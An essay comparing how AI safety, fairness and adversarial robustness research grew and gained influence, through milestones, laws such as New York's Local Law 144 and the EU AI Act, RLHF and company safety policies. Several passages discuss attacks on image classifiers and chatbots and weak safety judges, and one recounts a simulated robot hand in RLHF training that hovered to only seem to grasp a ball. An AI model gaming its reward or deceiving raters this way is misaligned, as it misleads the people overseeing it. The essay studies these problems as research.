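Fairness and alignment researchers both need somebody to say what a system ought to do before they can measure whether it does. Robustness researchers can usually skip that step, because nobody disputes that a slightly altered picture of a school bus still shows a school bus. Questions about values also attract lawyers, philosophers and politicians, who bring public attention and public money.

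Politicians were interested in fairness early on. In 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day review of big data, and the resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The report called for more technical expertise to stop this. According to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers of the first FAT/ML workshop presented it as an answer to that call. Fairness research, counted from 2008, was then six years old, while AI safety, counted from 2016, was seven when governments set up its institutes.

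Fairness research also depended on private money. NSF's first grant programmes for fairness and for AI safety each had a private co-funder and a budget of about $20 million. The first FAT* conference had grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook's research arm and others, as ACM FAccT announced in January 2018. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) surveyed people involved in the conference for *Four Years of FAccT* and found that some were concerned about the size of industry's role, so unease about private backers isn't unique to AI safety. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the survey can't show how common that concern was.

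The comparison is weaker for conferences. FAT/ML led to a flagship conference, FAT*, within four years, and ethics researchers still publish much of their work at specialised conferences, while safety researchers rarely do. IASEAI's conference could still grow into a flagship. The first FAT* conference had 17 peer-reviewed papers and a little over 450 attendees. It had 70 papers in its third year and 206 in 2025. The third-year total was not much higher than the 58 items in IASEAI's proceedings.

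Governments also had different work to do in the two fields. Lenders and Oloo found that 12% of fairness papers in 2016 focused on a particular use of algorithms, such as health care or criminal justice, and 28% did by 2023. Banks, employers and courts already had laws and regulators when fairness researchers began to study them. A general-purpose chatbot had no obvious regulator, but a regulator that enforces equal treatment in lending can extend its work to lending software, which is probably one reason why no government built a large institute for fairness.

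### The case for robustness

Robustness is the closest match to AI safety in average lag. In both fields, the main machine learning conferences accepted the papers, so researchers had no pressing need for a conference of their own. Each field took ten years to get one, but the equal lags are partly luck, because AI safety's depends on which conferences count. Counting IASEAI's invitation-only meeting in 2025 would shorten the lag to nine years, and excluding conferences shared with ethics research would leave AI safety without a conference of its own.

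In both fields, the number of papers also rose steeply after a technical change gave ordinary machine learning researchers something new to experiment on. Robustness researchers had deep image classifiers that anyone could download and attack. Safety researchers have had capable chatbots since late 2022, so a student can now test whether a model deceives its user instead of arguing about whether a future one might. Researchers in both fields collect similar evidence by measuring how often an attack or a safeguard succeeds on a standard set of inputs.

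The resemblance is weaker in the years before papers began to multiply. In robustness, that growth began in 2017, and a centre, a course, a textbook and public grants followed within two years, as we would expect if universities and agencies respond to research that is already popular. Early supporters of AI safety funded the field in the hope that research would follow. It had a dedicated centre in 2016, a graduate course in 2018 and several workshop series in 2019, yet only nine safety papers appeared at the three main machine learning conferences in 2019.

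Because of that difference, the similar averages don't show that AI safety and robustness developed at a similar pace. AI safety's average of 5.0 years combines three milestones reached within two years with four that took seven to ten. Robustness reached most of its milestones four to six years after 2013.

### The case for neither

A different explanation is that AI safety followed its own path because laboratories and nonprofits built it and universities joined later. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit, and several of the people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. Most newcomers still seem to train in courses and fellowships outside universities. *Whose Safety?* draws on a 2023 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which described AI safety researchers as a close community with shared commitments, its own methods and overlapping funding.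 *Whose Safety?* adds that this community developed mainly outside universities.

Who controlled each step explains AI safety's two bursts better than a comparison with either fairness or robustness does. Donors and nonprofits can pay for a workshop, a centre or a fellowship without anyone else's approval, and those came early. The steps that depended on conference reviewers, an American funding agency or a government opening an institute came only after 2022.

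It is much less convincing as an account of who does the research now. In ETO's data on safety articles from 2019 to 2024, eight of the ten most productive organisations are universities or state research academies. Carnegie Mellon is first with 646 articles and Tsinghua second with 588. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten most productive companies, the last of which is Baidu with 76 articles. ETO's broad definition of safety favours universities, but the narrower count of conference papers supports the same conclusion, since most of the 2026 papers had no known link to an established safety organisation or funder.

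Article counts understate the companies' importance. In ETO's data, the leading company's articles averaged about 200 citations each, more than twice as many as Carnegie Mellon's. Companies also keep some of their research private. But companies were important in robustness too, so work inside companies can't be what sets AI safety apart. Several of the researchers who discovered adversarial examples worked at Google, as did all three who wrote the follow-up paper on how to make them quickly.

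AI safety's early dependence on donors and nonprofits sets it apart from both fields, as do its government institutes. Otherwise, its pace is slightly closer to that of robustness, which has the more similar average lag whether early or late start dates are used. Fairness is the better comparison for how AI safety is funded and for the arguments that follow from that funding.

### Why two fields are not enough

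People compare AI safety with fairness and robustness because those fields became established. Both had enough papers, money and supporters for someone to write their histories, so their lags show only how long successful fields took. Suppose ten research topics begin in the same year, three get their own conference after ten years, and the other seven never do. The lag among the successful topics is ten years, but a topic chosen at random at the start had only a 30% chance of getting a conference by then.

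Some fields also pass several milestones and then break up. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had a series of conferences from 1946 to 1953, a founding book by Norbert Wiener in 1948, and later its own journals. But it never became a standard department in American universities, and engineers, biologists and computer scientists took over its topics. AI safety could break up in the same way while its research continues. Companies already use reward learning to train chatbots, and many of the people doing that work probably don't think of themselves as safety researchers.

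With only two comparison fields, a near match can easily be a coincidence. If the average lags of all three fields were random draws from the same distribution, each would have a one-in-three chance of falling between the other two. AI safety's average lag of 5.0 years falls between the other fields' 4.6 and 9.3 years, but that alone doesn't indicate whether its development was unusual.

Fairness and robustness may not be two separate cases. They began five years apart, yet both gained a centre, a course, a textbook and a grant programme, and saw a take-off in papers, between 2017 and 2019. If each field had matured at its own speed, robustness should have reached these milestones several years after fairness. It seems more likely that the growth of machine learning brought money, students and attention to both at once. In that case, most of the 4.7-year difference between their average lags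 comes from their different start dates. *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* similarly links the rise in fairness papers to the growth of machine learning research and the spread of AI products.

Calendar dates are therefore a useful check on the lags. AI safety had a centre and a course at about the same time as the other two fields, but it was four years behind both on public grants, five or six on a textbook, and six or seven on the rise in papers. A large and growing discipline helped some neighbouring topics more than others. Robustness researchers could use the boom of 2017 to 2019 straight away because image classifiers already had the faults they studied, whereas most of the systems that alignment researchers worried about didn't exist yet.

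The widest definitions of AI safety include robustness, so under them the 2017 take-off, the 2019 textbook and grants, and the 2023 conference would also count as AI safety milestones. AI safety's average lag from 2016 would then fall to 2.3 years, making it faster than robustness itself. That figure is meaningless because it includes results from work that began before AI safety's start year.

The narrow counts reduce the overlap but don't remove it. In *Whose Safety?*, 549 of the 2,182 safety papers, about a quarter, are on red-teaming and adversarial robustness, and someone could reasonably assign all of them to robustness. This overlap inflates the size of the AI safety field, but it didn't cause the rise in papers. Even if all 549 came from 2024 or 2025, the remaining safety papers would still average more than 650 a year over those two years, compared with at most 160 in 2023.

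### ChatGPT and the pace before it

AI safety reached five of its eight milestones after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of this progress came from the field maturing and how much from a sudden change in public interest. For example, ChatGPT could have led to both the papers and the government institutes that appeared at about the same time, without either having much effect on the other. Their timing alone therefore doesn't show that the research persuaded governments to act.

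Leaving out everything that followed ChatGPT would also be unfair, because particular events helped the other fields. Fairness papers took off about two years after ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, and robustness papers took off about four years after the discovery of adversarial examples. ChatGPT differed from these events mainly in its size and its source. The discovery of adversarial examples came from robustness research itself, and the COMPAS investigation was about the kind of harm fairness researchers studied. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a product, although safety researchers had helped develop the reward learning that made it useful.

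Some of the later milestones were in progress before ChatGPT came out. NSF had been negotiating its safety programme for months, and AAAI must have already planned its first safety track, because researchers submitted papers for the February 2023 conference in the summer of 2022. The British taskforce had no such work behind it before ChatGPT, and it is hard to imagine a prime minister turning it into a permanent institute in 2023 if the public had never used a chatbot.

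Paper counts from before ChatGPT give a rough idea of where the field was heading. Safety papers made up 0.3% of papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2019 and 1.0% in 2022. If the share had kept growing at that rate, about 42% a year, it would have reached 2.8% in 2025. Measured from 2020, when there were more safety papers to count, growth was 16% a year, which would have led to a share of only 1.5% in 2025. The actual share that year was 6.1%, between two and four times the projected shares.

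Judged by milestones, AI safety's pace seems even slower. It had a workshop series, a centre and a course by 2018, but reached no further milestones in the next four years. Fairness had the same three at the end of 2017, and within two years it also had a conference, a textbook, public grants and a rapidly growing number of papers. At the end of 2022, AI safety was six years old, counting from 2016. At the same age, fairness had only a workshop series, while robustness had every milestone except a conference.

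Before ChatGPT, AI safety looked like a field that donors had helped start quickly but that most machine learning researchers had not joined. Without ChatGPT, the NSF would probably have awarded its grants at about the same time. The rise in papers would probably have come some years later, when capable language models became common research tools, and governments might still have no AI safety institutes.

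## From milestones to influence

AI companies adopted a training method from AI safety research before the field had a textbook, a public grant programme or a conference of its own. Fairness and robustness researchers reached most of their milestones some years before lawmakers acted on their subjects. But New York City has barely enforced the best-known fairness law, and the EU has postponed the robustness requirement in its AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest.

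Influence is a traceable effect of a field's work on what developers do or governments require. Dates alone can't establish it, so each case needs an account of who brought the idea from the researchers to the company or the legislature.

### Fairness audits and New York's hiring law

One fairness audit changed commercial products within months. In February 2018, at the first FAT* conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, which tested three companies' software for telling men from women in photographs. IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's misclassified 20.8%. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August, IBM's error rate had halved and Microsoft's had fallen to 1.5%. Amazon's software did far worse. It had not been measured earlier, so it may also have improved, but all three companies in the first audit had released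 new versions before the second.

New York City's Local Law 144 took longer and has achieved less. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it grew out of attempts to make the city government disclose its own algorithms. In early 2020, city council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored a bill on commercial hiring software instead. The council passed it in late 2021, and after two delays it took effect in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. The employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

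Fairness research had reached all seven of its milestones by 2019, so academic standing came before the law. How much it contributed is less clear. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, credit civil rights advocates with pushing the city to act, and the law's measure of bias comes from American employment law. That measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

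If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening tool, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign, under a convention called the four-fifths rule. The ratio is a loose version of statistical parity, which Dwork and colleagues had criticised ten years before the council voted. It does not take into account whether the rejected applicants were qualified. The city adopted the general idea of auditing algorithms, which researchers had done much to develop, but took its test from a much older legal convention.

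The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it may then face a claim under federal law. The council relied on publicity to lead applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to demand better tools. That can only work if people can find the audits.

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such tool. The paper takes its title from this uncertainty. The law applies if a tool's score counts for more than any other criterion. A company that gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each must publish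 an audit, but it would not have to if it weighted all three equally.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on the audits and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their results, because city fines can reach at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case.

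A longer search found more audits but no sign of general compliance. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. They also found that missing data could hide a problem. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so that the rate for women is 0.84 times the rate for men, and reject another 40 people who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the real rate for women would be 42 out of 140, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

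The city's enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller examined it for the two years to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

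Academic fairness researchers did more to expose the law's failure than to write the law. Gerchick et al. and Groves et al. both presented their studies at FAccT. Researchers in a field with its own conference can at least find out whether a policy worked, which may help the next legislature write a better one.

### Europe's duty to resist attack

The EU's AI Act is a better case of influence following research. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess borrowers or job applicants, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains how the legal terms differ from the scientific ones. In the Act, "robustness" concerns accidental errors and faults, while "cybersecurity" covers deliberate attacks, so what researchers call adversarial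 robustness falls mostly under cybersecurity.

Nolte and colleagues trace the duty to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines called for AI systems to withstand attack, and the Commission repeated the point in a 2020 White Paper. Its 2021 draft of the Act listed "adversarial examples" among the attacks that companies should guard against, and the final text of 2024 kept the phrase, which Szegedy and colleagues had introduced in 2013. Robustness research had reached six of its seven milestones by 2019, so in this case academic standing did come before influence on the law.

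The duty does not yet bind anyone. The Act leaves the technical details to standards, and a company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission proposed a delay that November. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect, six days before the duty was originally due to apply. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, so the delay also affects European applicants screened by the kind of software that New York's law covers. The new date for AI built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt.

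If the new date holds, this duty will first apply 14 years after the discovery of adversarial examples. A related duty took effect earlier, in August 2025, when the Act began requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack.

### Many papers, few defences

A law can require systems to resist attack even if no one knows how to make them do so. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, told a security conference in August 2019 that researchers had proposed several hundred defences and most had failed quickly. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) partly blamed poor testing.

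Carlini later gave alignment researchers a longer account in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By then, adversarial machine learning had produced over 9,000 papers. He illustrated the problem with a defence from a leading computer security conference. The protected classifier was right 92% of the time on ordinary pictures. When he ran the attack supplied with the defence, accuracy on a sample of pictures rose to 100%, even though the attack was supposed to cause mistakes. He reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

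The best work had also stalled. Accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs improved steadily until 2020, then levelled off for about four years. Carlini acknowledged that the problem might have been too hard, because researchers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the network and can alter any pixel. Real attackers often have less access. But researchers had chosen this problem themselves, and a young child can recognise the cat in an altered photograph that a network mistakes for guacamole.

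Carlini thought alignment researchers had chosen a harder problem than defending image classifiers. Testing an image defence properly is mostly routine, because a program can calculate which changes to the pixels to try. No formula can determine whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and text changes in whole words, which makes the automatic search much less effective. Carlini said he could test an image defence in two days but didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

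Carlini and three colleagues extended the argument in a paper at ICML 2026. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that people trying attacks by hand still beat automated methods at finding the worst failures of language models. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that judge makes mistakes and is itself vulnerable to attack. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does may get a near-perfect score while missing every harmful answer the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result may not hold a few months later.

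Rando and colleagues consider the reply that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be generally true, but argue that developers have made the average attack less likely to succeed while doing little about the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable. The lower average success rate is still relevant to a company deciding what to release, since most users aren't expert attackers and each extra barrier stops some people.

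Robustness research had the papers, the textbook, the grants and eventually the legal recognition, but its central problem is still unsolved. AI safety has inherited much of this problem, along with the researchers who now study attacks on chatbots.

### Learning from human feedback

The clearest case of AI safety research changing what developers do began with a June 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Two of the team, Christiano and Dario Amodei, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year earlier. The team wanted a way to train a system when nobody can write down the reward. For example, most people can recognise a backflip, but few could write a formula for one in terms of a simulated robot's joints.

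Their method has three steps, which repeat. The system tries things, and a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The system then learns by trial and error to earn a high score from the reward model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

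P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

When A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is about 73%. If people choose A more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores. The simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in nearly the same way, in November 2022, and other developers adopted similar methods. The compiler of the 2026 grants ledger counted 25 preprints from 2021 on learning from human feedback, and 1,777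 from 2025.

The method took five and a half years to get from the paper to a product used by millions. By then AI safety had reached only three of its seven milestones. The people who invented the method worked for the companies that adopted it, so they didn't have to persuade a regulator or wait for their students to find jobs. Universities also contributed indirectly. Robotics researchers had spent years studying how machines can learn from people's judgements, and Christiano had a doctorate from Berkeley.

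Whether the method made AI safer is a separate question. It makes a model more likely to refuse a dangerous request and to do what an ordinary user means. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which sped up the race between companies that many safety researchers fear. Another problem is that people can reward behavior that only looks right. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer on a subject they don't understand can be misled in much the same way.

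### From company policies to state laws

AI safety research also influenced developers' own safety rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, with help from the non-profit ARC Evals (now METR). Under the policy, the company tests each new model for dangerous abilities against thresholds set in advance. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

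Academic standing had little to do with this. A non-profit and a few companies worked out the idea, and governments then encouraged others to copy it. Few conference papers deal with dangerous-capability evaluations, the tests at the centre of these frameworks, so counting papers would have been a poor way to predict which part of the field companies would write into their policies.

State legislators then turned part of this practice into law. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill backed by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. He asked a group led by scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to suggest an alternative. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and that September Newsom signed SB 53, a less demanding bill that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish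 a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law in 2026.

Universities mattered more at this stage than they had in 2023, mainly because Newsom trusted eminent scholars. Few of these scholars had made their careers in AI safety, and the field's own centres, courses and conferences seem to have had little to do with their appointment. But by 2025 AI safety had textbooks, grants and a fast-growing literature, which probably made it easier for such scholars to treat catastrophic risk as a respectable subject.

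California's SB 53 makes developers publish a framework without specifying which dangers should stop a release, much as New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish a ratio without setting a minimum. But SB 53 has the advantage that it covers a handful of very large companies that can't plausibly claim to be exempt, and it also makes them keep to what they publish.

### Did academic standing matter?

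The table shows how many of the seven milestones from the lag comparison each field had reached by the end of each year. Years run from 2008 for fairness, 2013 for robustness and 2016 for AI safety.

| Change | Year | Years from the field's start | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies correct face analysis software (fairness) | 2018 | 10 | 6 |
| New York City passes Local Law 144 (fairness) | 2021 | 13 | 7 |
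| European Commission drafts a duty to resist attack (robustness) | 2021 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, trained on human feedback (AI safety) | 2022 | 6 | 3 |
| Anthropic publishes the first company framework (AI safety) | 2023 | 7 | 4 |
| California passes SB 53 (AI safety) | 2025 | 9 | 6 |

One view is that influence follows academic standing by several years, because officials consult people with university posts and take their terms from an established literature. The AI Act fits this view well, as does *Gender Shades*, which reached the public through a new conference with recognised reviewers. Local Law 144 fits only in its dates. AI safety also fits less easily, because its earliest large effect on developers came when it had reached three of the seven milestones.

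Another view is that AI safety bypassed academia and gained influence through laboratories and governments. Learning from human feedback, the company frameworks and the government institutes that opened in 2023 are all evidence for this view. But this route depended on a few people holding the right jobs at a few companies, and companies can withdraw their support. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling systems much more capable than people and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded the team ten months later.

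A more pessimistic view is that formal standing doesn't secure results, whoever grants it. European law made robustness a duty even though researchers had no defences that worked. The world's first law on auditing hiring software addressed fairness researchers' concerns, but hardly any employers published an audit.

Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026 is a good test of the pessimistic view, because conditions were about as favourable as possible. Safety researchers had founded the company, it had invented this type of policy, and the field had by then reached nearly all its milestones. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version, in force from 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.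 Instead, it promised regular reports on risk and a public plan for improving safety.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the pledge. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may achieve nothing. Another two and a half years of textbooks, grants and papers did not reduce what Anthropic would lose by pausing, which had grown as competition increased.

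SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months but didn't prevent the change. The law lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It therefore left the decision to the company but guaranteed that the public would learn of it, which has some value.

The pessimistic view passes this test, with a qualification. Academic standing was never the reason for the pledge, so the episode can't show that a stronger academic field couldn't have protected it. A more specific explanation fits all the cases better. Research seems to have a lasting effect when it suits the company that has to act on it, or when a law sets a definite requirement and somebody checks compliance. Companies kept learning from human feedback because it improved their products, and the face analysis companies fixed their software because the errors embarrassed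 them and were cheap to correct. Pausing is expensive, and so is publishing evidence of one's own discrimination. None of the American laws described here sets a definite requirement for how safe or fair a system must be.

### If a centre opened in December 2026

A donor or government that wants to influence AI developers has to consider how long an investment takes to work. A university AI safety centre or doctoral programme that opens in December 2026 would begin to have influence at the end of 2029 if the lag is 3 years, 2031 if it is 5, 2034 if it is 8 and 2036 if it is 10.

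The range is loosely based on how long earlier research took to have influence. Three years would suit a centre that hires established researchers immediately. Learning from human feedback took a little over five years to go from paper to mass-market product, adversarial examples took eight to reach a draft law, and fairness research took ten to change commercial software. A doctoral programme is unlikely to be at the fast end of the range. Its first students would probably start in autumn 2027 and graduate around 2032, though they could publish useful papers well before then.

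Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

- **AI Futures Project.** In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads this forecasting group, put his median date for an "automated coder" at mid-2028. By that he means the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
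- **Metaculus.** In July 2026 users of this forecasting website expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weak version has to pass several tests of language and mathematics and learn an old video game. The full version must also hold a two-hour conversation without experts identifying it as a machine, and assemble a model car from its instructions.
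- **Forecasting Research Institute.** This group asked its panel when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a survey from spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records.

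The early dates are for narrower achievements, so they don't necessarily contradict 2050. A company could automate its programming in 2028 and still be decades from a system that outperforms the best lawyers and managers. But a system that can do AI research may be dangerous long before it can do every other job, and the Metaculus requirement to build a model car has little to do with that danger. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The later dates should therefore carry somewhat less weight as deadlines for safety work.

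If an investment starts at time S with lag L, and the forecast event happens at time T, the investment has

max(0, T − S − L)

years of influence beforehand. The table gives the results for a start at the end of 2026, taking the middle of 2050 for the experts' date. The first row is for a one-year grant or fellowship.

| Lag | Influence begins | Years before an automated coder (mid-2028) | Years before the first general AI system (October 2032) | Years before expert-level AI (mid-2050) |
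|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | End of 2027 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 22.5 |
| 3 years | End of 2029 | 0 | 2.8 | 20.5 |
| 5 years | End of 2031 | 0 | 0.8 | 18.5 |
| 8 years | End of 2034 | 0 | 0 | 15.5 |
| 10 years | End of 2036 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |

No new centre has any effect before mid-2028, even with the shortest lag. For a date in October 2032, the exact lag matters a great deal, because a centre that takes three years has more than three times as long to be useful as one that takes five, and one that takes eight is too late. By 2050, the difference between five and eight years hardly matters.

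The table makes short projects look better than they are, because their effects fade. Suppose the results of a one-year grant stay useful for three years, while a centre keeps producing new ones. The grant gives three years of influence before October 2032 and a centre with a five-year lag gives 0.8, so the centre would have to do nearly four times as much good per year to match it. If we count until mid-2050 instead, the grant still gives only three years and the centre gives 18.5. A centre can also close, as the Future of Humanity Institute did.

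Uncertainty between the forecasts doesn't necessarily favour short projects. If each of the three dates is equally likely, the five-year centre averages 6.4 years of influence, more than twice the grant's average of 2.2 (from 0.5, 3 and 3 years), because the long scenario contains so many more years. The main argument against relying on this average is that a year of work may be worth much more if advanced AI is close. There is no second chance in the short scenario, whereas in the long one somebody else can found the centre in 2035, when people will know more about which problems matter.

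### What pays off soonest

Fellowships suit short timelines because they last only weeks, so someone who starts in summer 2027 could finish a first project before the end of the year. But employers already have trouble finding senior people to supervise newcomers, and a fellow who then has no supervisor or salary may contribute little by 2028. Fellowships for experienced engineers and security specialists partly avoid this problem, because these people need less supervision and can soon supervise others.

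Paying existing researchers to switch to AI safety is probably quicker still. Most of the growth in AI safety papers has come from people with no known link to the field's own organisations, so a large number of trained researchers are evidently willing to work on these problems. They already have laboratories, students and reputations. A one-year grant modelled on AI Forge may be long enough for an established group to test whether a safeguard works.

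Carlini's account gives reason not to measure influence by the number of papers. Many talented robustness researchers spent years on defences that a competent attacker broke in days. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers aiming to advance the science choose small problems with a precise definition of success, as the image researchers did, and that those studying real systems focus on attacks whose harm is clear. A funder could apply this advice by paying an independent group to attack each proposed defence before anyone relies on it. That would cost far less than a centre and would produce results whichever forecast proves right.

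The postponement of the AI Act has also given robustness researchers a chance to shape how companies test their software. Companies need standards that define resistance to attack in practice, preferably well before December 2027. A researcher who helps write them now could influence what every supplier of hiring or credit software in Europe has to test about a year later. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will be too late to work on the first version of the standards but in time for the first revision.

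Centres, doctoral programmes and textbooks make most sense for someone who gives real weight to AI timelines that extend beyond the early 2030s. They are also the usual way to produce senior researchers, who are now in short supply and cannot be trained in a 12-week fellowship. A donor who expects an automated coder in 2028 has little reason to found a centre, but might still pay an existing one to hire two experienced people next spring.
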